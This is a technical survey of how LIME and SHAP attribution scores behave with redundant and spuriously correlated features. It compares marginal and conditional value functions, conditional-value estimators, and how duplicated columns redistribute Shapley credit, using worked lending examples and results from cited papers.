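# Redundant and spuriously correlated features in LIME and SHAP explanations, and explanations by feature subsets

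## What LIME and SHAP compute

Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number, called an attribution score, for how much it contributed to that prediction. The most widely used are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, from 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, from 2017). A bank might use either to tell a rejected applicant which entries on the form counted against them. When inputs carry overlapping information, both methods can produce scores that repeat one reason several times or credit an input that the model ignores. These problems come from how the scores are calculated, which this section describes.

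A model here is a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number, such as a price or the probability that a borrower will repay. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as a column in a table, a word in a document, or a patch of an image. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs, while a local explanation explains its output for a single $x$. A feature that matters a great deal overall may not matter at all for a particular $x$. LIME and SHAP give local explanations, and their general-purpose forms only need to run $f$ on inputs and record the outputs.

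The scores describe a model rather than the world. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of classifier on the same ten features of 1,500 people from a British health database to identify those with a history of heart attack. The four had comparable accuracy, but body mass index came third in SHAP's ranking for one of them and last for two others.

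### LIME: a linear fit around one prediction

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, which replaces the model near $x$ with a function simple enough to read. LIME first translates $x$ into a string of ones and zeros. For a text, each entry records whether a given word is present; for an image, whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. $x$ itself is therefore all ones. The model may work on a different representation, such as word embeddings.

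LIME then perturbs the input. It picks at random how many entries to keep and which ones, and switches the rest off, giving a variant $z'$. It converts $z'$ back into a real input $z$ (the document with some words deleted, say), queries the model, and stores $f(z)$. After a few thousand rounds there is a small artificial dataset of variants and outputs. Each variant gets a weight for its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Finally LIME fits a linear function $g$ to the dataset by minimising

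$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In their text experiments Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any $g$ with more than $K$ words and zero otherwise. Finding the best $K$-word function exactly is intractable, so they chose the words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted those $K$ by ordinary least squares. The fitted coefficients are the attribution scores. A positive one counts as evidence for the predicted class and a negative one as evidence against it.

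A numerical column such as income has no obvious "off" value, so LIME divides it into bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. LIME splits each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each of 5,000 samples, it picks a bin at random, independently for each column, and draws a value from that bin. A column's binary entry is 1 if the sampled value is in the same bin as the value in $x$. The score therefore applies to a statement like "income is in the top quarter" rather than to income itself.

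The default weighting is only weakly local. A sample that falls outside $x$'s bin in $k$ of the $d$ columns gets the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, with $\nu = \sqrt{0.75\,d}$. A sample that shares no bin with $x$ has $k = d$, so for any $d$ its weight is $e^{-2/3}$, or about 0.51, roughly half the weight of a sample that matches $x$'s bin in every column.

LIME fits its linear model with ridge regression, which mildly penalizes large coefficients, though Garreau and von Luxburg found it indistinguishable from plain least squares at 5,000 samples. According to its documentation, the LIME package includes at most ten features in an explanation by default.

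Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for those values. The formula is easiest to interpret in the limit where all samples have equal weight. There, the coefficient of column $j$ is a constant (4/3 for four bins) times the difference between the average output over samples that share $x$'s bin in column $j$ and the average output over all samples. With a finite number of samples, the coefficients vary from run to run, so they usually plotted a hundred repetitions.

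### Shapley values: dividing a prediction among its features

SHAP is based on a method from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for splitting a joint payoff among cooperating players in a way that reflects what each contributed. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. This requires a value function $v(S)$, which specifies what the model is taken to output when only the features in a set $S$ are known. There is more than one reasonable choice of $v$, and the choices give different scores whenever features depend on one another.

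Given $v$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The formula looks worse than it is. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, and note how much $v$ changes at the moment feature $i$ appears. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ came before $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the average change over all orders. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write the sum out for three players:

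$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\bigl(v(1)-v(\emptyset)\bigr) + \tfrac16\bigl(v(12)-v(2)\bigr) + \tfrac16\bigl(v(13)-v(3)\bigr) + \tfrac13\bigl(v(123)-v(23)\bigr),$$

with $v(12)$ short for $v(\{1,2\})$.

Many other averages are conceivable. The case for this one rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the gap between the prediction and the output with nothing known.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them get equal scores.
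- Dummy: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives players outside $T$ a score of zero, and symmetry and efficiency give each player in $T$ a score of $1/|T|$. Every value function that is zero when no players are present is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its scores too.

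Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the same formula in a different way. They considered every explanation of the form $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, a class that includes LIME's, and required three properties: the scores must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. Again, only Shapley values satisfy all three. This result establishes how to divide $v$ but doesn't help in choosing $v$, which Sarpong and Commey regard as often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

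The two methods also compare a prediction with slightly different baselines. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the probability that person A will crash a car. Shapley values show how much each feature contributes to the difference between A's predicted probability and the average for everyone with a licence. LIME's scores start from the average for people similar to A.

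### KernelSHAP: the same scores from a regression

The exact formula needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets of features. With 20 features that is already more than a million evaluations, and a single evaluation may itself average over many calls to the model. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids the full count by way of a regression. It looks for the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \neq N} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\,\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,$$

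subject to two hard constraints: $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$, and $\phi_0$ plus all the scores equals $v(N)$. Lundberg and Lee proved that when the sum runs over every subset, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear function to the model's output on inputs with some features switched off, but they weight those inputs differently. LIME's weights shrink steadily as more features go missing, while the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the features. With ten features, a subset of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five gets about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen heuristically and do not recover the Shapley values, so LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction.

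In practice, KernelSHAP evaluates a random sample of subsets and solves the regression on those. A standard technique is to pair every sampled subset with its complement. Why this worked so well was unclear until Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that pairing yields exactly the estimates one would get by also fitting every two-feature interaction. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed the probability of sampling subsets of each size. They proved an accuracy guarantee for a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and measured about half the error of the version in the SHAP software library. These methods improve the estimate of $\phi$ for a given $v$, but no amount of sampling corrects a fault in $v$ itself.

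### Dependence, redundancy and two kinds of spurious correlation

Two features are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other, as with income and postcode in most countries. Otherwise they are independent, like two separate coin tosses. Correlation in the usual statistical sense measures only linear dependence. Aas and colleagues note that fully independent features are very rare in real data.

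Redundancy is a stronger condition, under which a feature adds no information once the other features are known. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) sets out a common formal definition from Yu and Liu (2004), which applies to features that have some bearing on the target, the quantity to predict. Such a feature is redundant to a set if the set contains a group $M$ such that, given $M$, the feature is independent of the target and of every remaining feature. A looser definition requires only that the feature be independent of the target given the whole set. Using it would also discard features that add no information about the target to that set but become informative in combination with something outside it.

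The simplest redundant feature is an exact copy of another column, as *Toward better feature weighting algorithms* (2015) notes, but a feature can also be redundant to a group of features without being correlated with any one of them. For example, if two columns record fair coin tosses and a third records whether they match, the third is uncorrelated with either coin but completely determined by the two together. Pairwise correlation tables, the usual check for redundancy, miss such cases. Redundancy is a property of the data, so the model may or may not use a redundant feature.

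In statistics, a "spurious correlation" is an association without a causal link, produced by coincidence or by some third factor. Machine-learning researchers use the term more broadly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does social harm. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, formally defines it as an association between a label and an attribute that does not predict the label. All these uses refer to an association in the data that does not reflect the relation the model is meant to learn.

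An explanation that highlights a misleading feature can be correct, because the model may rely on that feature. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction correctly gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

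In other cases the explanation credits a feature the model does not use. Suppose a model uses body mass index but not weight. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes how one common choice of $v$ spreads credit across correlated features, so weight can still receive a score, while another choice credits the features the model's formula depends on. Whether such credit is an error depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts a loan applicant, who wants to know why this model produced this decision, with a biologist searching for relevant genes. Shared credit misinforms the applicant but can help the biologist find more of the relevant genes.

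On a bar chart of scores, a tall bar beside a feature that should not matter can mean either that the model relies on a misleading feature or that the model is sound and the explanation is misleading. The first problem calls for different training data or a different model design, and the second calls for a different explanation.

### A loan decision with a duplicated column

A small lending model has both dependence and redundancy in it. The model receives three yes-or-no features. $A$ is 1 if the applicant's income is high, and $B$ is 1 if the credit history is clean. $C$ is an exact copy of $B$, the sort of thing that happens when a bank merges two databases and keeps the same column under two names. The model approves the loan if $A$ and $B$ are both 1:

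$$f(A,B,C) = A \cdot B.$$

The formula does not use $C$. Among applicants, $A$ and $B$ are independent, and each equals 1 half the time. The applicant whose decision we want to explain has $A = B = C = 1$, and the model approves the loan.

Three binary features allow eight combinations, but only the four in which $B$ and $C$ agree ever occur, each with probability 1/4: $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The model approves one applicant in four, so if the baseline is that average, the three Shapley values for an approved applicant sum to $1 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$. $B$ and $C$ are each redundant given the other, but deleting both would remove the credit history altogether. A model that computed $A \cdot C$ instead would make the same decision for every possible applicant. The two models could differ only on inputs where $B$ and $C$ disagree, which cannot occur because both are copies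 of the same record.

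## How the two methods fill in missing features

Most models cannot run with an input left blank. To find a lending model's output given only an applicant's income, LIME and SHAP have to fill in the other columns, and the scores depend on the values they use. The Shapley formula only averages differences between values of $v$, so any change in how $v$ fills the gaps directly affects the scores.

### The marginal and conditional rules

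Let $x_S$ stand for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features, treated as random. The marginal value function (also called interventional) averages the model's output over the unknown features as they occur in the population, whatever the known ones happen to be:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function (also called observational) averages only over values that go with the known ones:

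$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

We can compute both values from a table of past applicants. For the marginal value, we overwrite the columns in $S$ with the current applicant's values in every row, run the model on each altered row and average the outputs. For the conditional value, we keep only the rows that already match the applicant on $S$ and average the model's outputs on those. In the lending model $f = A \cdot B$, suppose we know only that $C = 1$. The formula does not use $C$, so overwriting it changes no outputs, and the marginal value is the overall approval rate, 1/4. But $C$ is a copy of $B$, so every row with $C = 1$ also has $B = 1$. The model approves half of those rows, so the conditional value is 1/2.

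The two rules give the same result when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, the rules still give the same result if none or all of the features are known. The scores therefore add up to the same total under both, but the rules can divide that total differently among the features.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, though, and they offered feature independence as an optional assumption to simplify the computation. KernelSHAP makes that assumption. It draws $K$ rows $x^{(k)}$ from the training data and computes

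$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

which is the overwriting procedure. When features depend on one another, this estimates the marginal value, and drawing more rows only makes it a better estimate of the marginal value. Most other software does the same. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, went through the available packages and found that almost all of them compute marginal scores exclusively. A partial exception is one variant of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, which aims at conditional scores but is often severely biased.

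LIME has no explicit value function, but its perturbation of tabular data also breaks the dependence between features. Two identical columns always fall in the same quartile in real data, but in only a quarter of LIME's samples, because LIME picks each column's bin independently. KernelSHAP at least takes all the unknown columns from a single training row, so those values are consistent with each other, whereas LIME samples every column separately. LIME's sample weights do not correct this, because they depend on how many columns fall outside $x$'s bins, not on whether the combination is plausible.

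### An unused feature with a score

The simplest case in which the rules disagree comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model has two binary inputs and returns the first:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1.$$

In the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and each value occurs half the time. The four values of $v$ are then:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
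|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 1/2 |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Only the third row differs. Under the conditional rule, learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and therefore the output. Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ stays at its population average whatever $x_2$ is. With two features there are two orders in which to reveal them, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is

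$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(v(2) - v(\emptyset)\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(v(12) - v(1)\bigr).$$

The conditional rule gives the second feature a credit of $\tfrac12(x_1 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = x_1/2 - 1/4$, and the marginal rule gives it 0. When $x_1 = 1$, the output is half a point above average. Conditional SHAP then credits a quarter point to each feature, while marginal SHAP credits the whole half point to $x_1$.

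This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns $v$, and $x_2$ changes $v$ under the conditional rule. The Shapley axioms do not depend on whether $x_2$ also changes $f$.

The effect does not need a perfect copy. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the scores for a linear model $f = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional score of the first feature is

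$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\bigr),$$

while its marginal score is simply $\beta_1 x_1$. Set $\beta_1 = 0$, so that the model has no use for $x_1$, and the conditional score is still $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. It shrinks with the correlation but reaches zero only when the correlation does (or when $x_1$ happens to be at its mean).

The same thing happens in real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model trained to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model received age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, and including it among the scored features made the other four look less important under the conditional method. Conditional scores thus depend on which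 features the analyst chooses to score, including ones that the model never receives.

### The causal argument for the marginal rule

Janzing and colleagues regard the conditional score for $x_2$ as a plain mistake. They rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. We learn something about an applicant's likely postcode if we observe that their income is high, but not if we type a high number into the income field of the form, because changing the number does not change where the applicant lives.

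They therefore separate the real attributes of a person from the numbers fed to the model. Out in the world, income and postcode may influence each other or share a cause, and we may not know which. Inside the computer there is no such mystery: the inputs determine the output, and no input affects another. To measure what the inputs in $S$ do to the output $Y$, we set them to $x_S$ and leave the other inputs at their natural joint distribution. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks a value that someone has set,

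$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut computes the correct quantity and the official definition of SHAP is wrong. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to warn against trying to improve the software by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

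Rozenfeld extends the argument to criticize the conditional rule. Some variants of the Shapley value take a causal diagram as an extra input. For two features, he computes these causal scores for a diagram in which $x_1$ influences $x_2$, then for the reverse, and shows that their average is exactly the conditional Shapley value. He concludes that the conditional rule implicitly treats correlated features as causes of each other, and so is unsound whenever features are correlated.

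The algebra doesn't fully support that conclusion. A two-feature Shapley value is always an average over two orders, so the result gives a causal reading of conditional scores but doesn't rule out other readings. Conditional scores can also be read without reference to causes. As Aas and colleagues point out, the conditional expectation is the best guess of the model's output, in terms of squared error, for someone who has been told only $x_S$. On this reading, the quarter point for $x_2$ accurately measures how much a person learns about the prediction from being told $x_2$, but it would be a poor guide to what would happen if somebody edited $x_2$ on the form.

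### Impossible inputs

The marginal rule has a drawback too, because overwriting only some columns of a row can produce a person who could not exist. Rozenfeld, who favours the rule, gives the example of a model that takes age and possession of a driver's licence as inputs. Where nobody under 16 can hold a licence, the marginal rule may still evaluate the model on a child who has one.

The model will return a number for that child. But training fits a model only to the data it receives, and its output elsewhere depends on how that type of model extrapolates. Jullum and colleagues hold that such outputs have little practical relevance, and that averaging over them is part of why marginal scores can mislead when features are highly dependent. Two models can agree on every input that can occur and still get different marginal scores, as $A \cdot B$ and $A \cdot C$ do in the lending example.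 The conditional rule gives both models the same scores because it never evaluates them on applicants whose two copies of one record disagree. A developer can also change a model's outputs on impossible inputs without changing any real decision, so marginal scores can mislead people checking a model for bias.

Rozenfeld replies that these difficulties are practical ones, due to sparse data or poor extrapolation, and can be at least partly remedied, while the conditional rule is flawed in principle. When someone has to act on an explanation soon, the practical difficulties may well matter more. How much they matter depends on how many of the overwritten rows are implausible and how oddly the model behaves on them, and the scores show neither.

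### Letting the question decide

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that neither rule is right in general. The marginal rule suits the loan applicant's question about a particular model, and the conditional rule suits the biologist's question about the process that produced the data. The paper supports this with one experiment for each case.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten features to their population means, one at a time in that order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The ranking from marginal scores brought the log odds down much faster. This was nearly guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and for a linear function the marginal score $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$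 is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature $i$ moves to its mean $\mu_i$. The experiment illustrates what marginal scores measure, but it is less informative about real applicants, who often cannot change one entry on a form without changing others.

The second experiment used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked all the genes by average score under each method. Both rankings did better than chance, but the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 at every position in the list because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped.

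Marginal scores did about as well as the conditional scores when the model was an elastic net, a form of regression that tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional scores took six hours. A biologist who wants correlated genes to share credit can therefore change the model rather than the explanation method, at least when the model is linear.

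The paper also describes a use for the behaviour that Janzing and colleagues object to. If a developer has removed a sensitive attribute from a model, a conditional score for that attribute can show that the model's predictions still vary with it through other features, although a simple correlation analysis can show this too.

This position has not ended the dispute. Rozenfeld considers it and still rejects the conditional rule, while Jullum and colleagues still recommend that rule for practical use. But the position explains why the two camps disagree about whether the quarter point in Janzing's example is an error or a finding.

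### Estimating the conditional values

Anyone who wants conditional scores has to estimate how the unknown features behave given the known ones, for every subset $S$ that the computation visits. Aas and colleagues left the rest of KernelSHAP alone and replaced only this step. They proposed three basic estimators:

- The Gaussian estimator assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. Given $x_S$, the unknown features are then also normal, with mean $\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances in the training data. The estimator draws samples from that distribution and averages the model's outputs.
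- The copula estimator first converts each feature to a normal scale by its rank, applies the Gaussian method there, and converts the samples back. Single features can then have any shape, but the dependence between them still has to be of the Gaussian kind.
- The empirical estimator assumes no particular distribution. It weights each training row by $\exp(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D_S$ is the row's distance from $x$ measured on the known features only, and averages over the rows with the largest weights. As $\sigma$ grows, the weights even out and the method turns back into KernelSHAP.

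The empirical estimator works well when few features are known. When many are known, hardly any training row is close to the input being explained on all of them, and the Gaussian and copula estimators do better. So Aas and colleagues also tried combinations that use the empirical estimator when at most three features are known and either the Gaussian or the copula estimator when more are known.

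Explanations of real predictions have no ground truth, so the experiments used simulated data. Six designs had three features. The features were Gaussian, skewed with heavy tails, or split into two clusters, and the outcome was either a linear function of them or a sum of step functions. The model was a linear regression in the linear designs and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, in the others. Each design ran in ten batches, each with 2,000 training rows and 100 predictions to explain. The error was the average absolute difference between estimated and true Shapley values.

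In the linear design with Gaussian features, KernelSHAP performed well when the features were independent, but worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05, which is very weak. It also performed worse than all the proposed estimators in the other five designs. Among those estimators, the Gaussian one performed best on Gaussian features and the empirical one on the two clusters.

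Three other designs each had ten features, one of which did not affect the outcome. The errors for the design with skewed features and step functions were as follows.

| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

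The best combination had about a sixth of KernelSHAP's error. With a fixed $\sigma$, it takes about as long as KernelSHAP, but choosing $\sigma$ from the data is slow.

"True" in these experiments means the conditional Shapley value. KernelSHAP estimates the marginal one, so even a perfect estimate would count as wrong here whenever the features were correlated. The simulations of Janzing and colleagues instead treated the marginal value as correct. They used linear functions, for which this value is $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. As expected, the marginal method came closer to it. Both sets of experiments show how far apart the two quantities can be, but they can't show which one a user should want.

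On real data, the gap can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' account balances and transactions. KernelSHAP and the best combined estimator gave similar scores for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different scores for two that depended on many others. They also added up the scores within groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the combined estimator lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

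### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

The work of Aas and colleagues grew into shapr, an R package that Jullum and colleagues rewrote and extended to Python. The package keeps the original estimators and adds others. Some of the added ones train decision trees, or a neural network that handles all subsets at once, to generate plausible values for the unknown features. When every feature is categorical, the package can count how often each combination occurs.

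Another group of methods estimates $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ directly, without generating values for the missing features. The conditional expectation minimizes expected squared error, so a regression trained on squared error to predict $f(x)$ from $x_S$ alone estimates $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. One can fit a separate regression for each subset, which soon becomes infeasible as the number of features grows, or fit a single regression that also takes as input which features are known.

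The package also includes a measure for comparing estimators on real data, where the true values are unknown. It averages $\bigl(f(x) - \hat v(S)\bigr)^2$ over many predictions and subsets, where $\hat v$ is the estimated value function. No function of $x_S$ has a lower expected error than the true conditional value, so a lower average indicates a closer estimate. But the lowest attainable average is unknown, so the measure ranks estimators without showing whether any of them is accurate. It also measures the error in $\hat v$ rather than in the Shapley scores, and errors in $\hat v$ may cancel when the Shapley formula combines them.

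*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Gaussian assumption, with a covariance estimate that is more reliable in small samples. By default, the method fills in the unknown features with their conditional means and runs the model once, instead of averaging the model's output over many draws. The two approaches give the same result for a linear model, but they can differ for the XGBoost classifiers used in the paper's tests, because the output at the average input may not equal the average output. The method also samples fewer subsets whose members are highly correlated and reweights the sample to correct for this. This affects how quickly the estimates converge, but not the values they converge to.

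One of the synthetic datasets El Hamdi and colleagues used had four features in a chain, with correlations of about 0.99 between neighbours, and a class that depended only on the sign of the first feature. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over all four features, while the other methods in the comparison put most of it on the first or second. El Hamdi and colleagues count the concentrated scores as a failure, but those scores could be correct by the marginal standard if the classifier relied mainly on those columns. The comparison did not include shapr, and an even spread of credit is not in itself evidence that the scores are close to the true conditional values.

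*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2026) speeds up the regression approach that fits a linear regression for each subset, which requires $2^d$ regressions for $d$ features. Aanes combines the regressions into one large system of equations, most of whose entries are zero, and solves it in one step using software built for such systems. The table compares the recommended version with shapr, which can either fit every subset or sample subsets until the scores stabilise.

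| Data | Features | All regressions at once | shapr, every subset | shapr, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 11 | 3.7 seconds | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Life expectancy | 16 | 1.1 minutes | 131 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Simulated | 21 | 2.2 minutes | not run | 6.5 seconds |

On the simulated data, shapr's sampling needed only 200 subsets and finished far sooner than the joint method, which used all 2,097,152. On the income data, the sampling used every subset, so it saved almost nothing. Where shapr also fitted every subset, the two sets of scores were nearly identical because both methods solved the same regressions. With more than about 21 features, the joint method runs out of memory on a computer with 64 gigabytes. The explained models were linear in all three cases, so the timings do not show how well a linear regression approximates the conditional values of a model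 with strong interactions.

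## How redundant features divide and shift credit

The lending model $A \cdot B$ approves applicants who have both a high income ($A$) and a clean credit history ($B$). Feature $C$ is a copy of $B$. Adding $C$ doesn't affect the model's decisions, but it can change every feature's score, including $A$'s.

### Adding a copy of a column

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derived the effect for the conditional value function. Under that rule, knowing $B$ is as good as knowing $C$ or both:

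$$v(B) = v(C) = v(BC), \qquad v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC).$$

Three features can appear in six orders. $A$ comes first in two of them and adds $v(A) - v(\emptyset)$. In the other four, at least one copy of the credit history has already appeared, so $A$ adds $v(AB) - v(B)$. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\bigl(v(A) - v(\emptyset)\bigr) + \tfrac23\bigl(v(AB) - v(B)\bigr).$$

$B$ adds something only if it appears before $C$. It comes first in two orders and directly after $A$ in one. In the remaining three, $C$ has already supplied the information. The same holds for $C$ with the roles swapped, so

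$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13\bigl(v(B) - v(\emptyset)\bigr) + \tfrac16\bigl(v(AB) - v(A)\bigr).$$

Without $C$ there are only two orders, and all of these weights become 1/2. For the approved applicant, $v(\emptyset) = 1/4$, $v(A) = v(B) = 1/2$ and $v(AB) = 1$, which gives these scores:

| Features scored | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $B$ and $C$ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 3/8 | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |
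| $A$, $B$, $C$ | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Income and credit history tie when each has one column. Once credit history has a duplicate column, income scores two and a half times as much as either credit column. Adding the two credit scores together doesn't restore the tie, because credit history's total has fallen from 3/8 to 1/3.

Subtracting the two sets of formulas shows when this happens. The copy changes the total for the credit history by

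$$\tfrac16\Bigl[\bigl(v(B) - v(\emptyset)\bigr) - \bigl(v(AB) - v(A)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

In the lending model, a clean history adds 1/4 on its own and 1/2 once we know income is high, so the two copies together score 1/24 less than the original. If the bank approved anyone with a high income or a clean history, their combined score would instead rise from 1/8 to 1/6. If the history added the same amount in both cases, the two copies would split the original score evenly and $A$ would keep its score.

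More copies make the distortion worse. With nine identical credit columns, $A$ scores 19/40 and each credit column scores about 0.03. Someone reading a ranked list of features could easily miss that credit history mattered.

Kumar and colleagues stress that the analyst decides which columns to score. Suppose $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is an innocuous one that happens to match it perfectly. Two fairness audits of the same function would then assign $B$ different amounts of influence if one scored both columns and the other scored only $B$.

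Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, studied how redundant columns affect a trained network. They trained a small network on two informative features, then added two random linear combinations of those features and two columns of noise, and trained again. The labels still depended only on the original two features. Summing the parts of the new SHAP explanations did not recover the original scores.

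In another experiment, SHAP scores seemed to shrink when the two informative features became correlated. The cause was a change in the background data that SHAP uses to compute the average prediction, rather than the correlation itself. The scores returned almost to their old values when Barr and colleagues supplied the original background data.

### Why averaging over orders credits redundant features

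A feature can be redundant without being a copy of another. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, in which each variable after the first equals the previous one plus independent noise. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two features add no information about $Y$.

The value function is the variance in $Y$ that a set of features can explain across the whole dataset, so the scores are global. $X_1$ and each noise term have variance 1, so $X_1$ alone explains 1 unit of the variance of $Y$, $X_2$ explains 2 and $X_3$ explains 3. A set of several features explains as much as the member closest to $Y$. The table shows what each feature adds in each order, where 2-1-3 means $X_2$ first, then $X_1$, then $X_3$.

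| Feature | 1-2-3 | 1-3-2 | 2-1-3 | 2-3-1 | 3-1-2 | 3-2-1 | Average (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11/6 |

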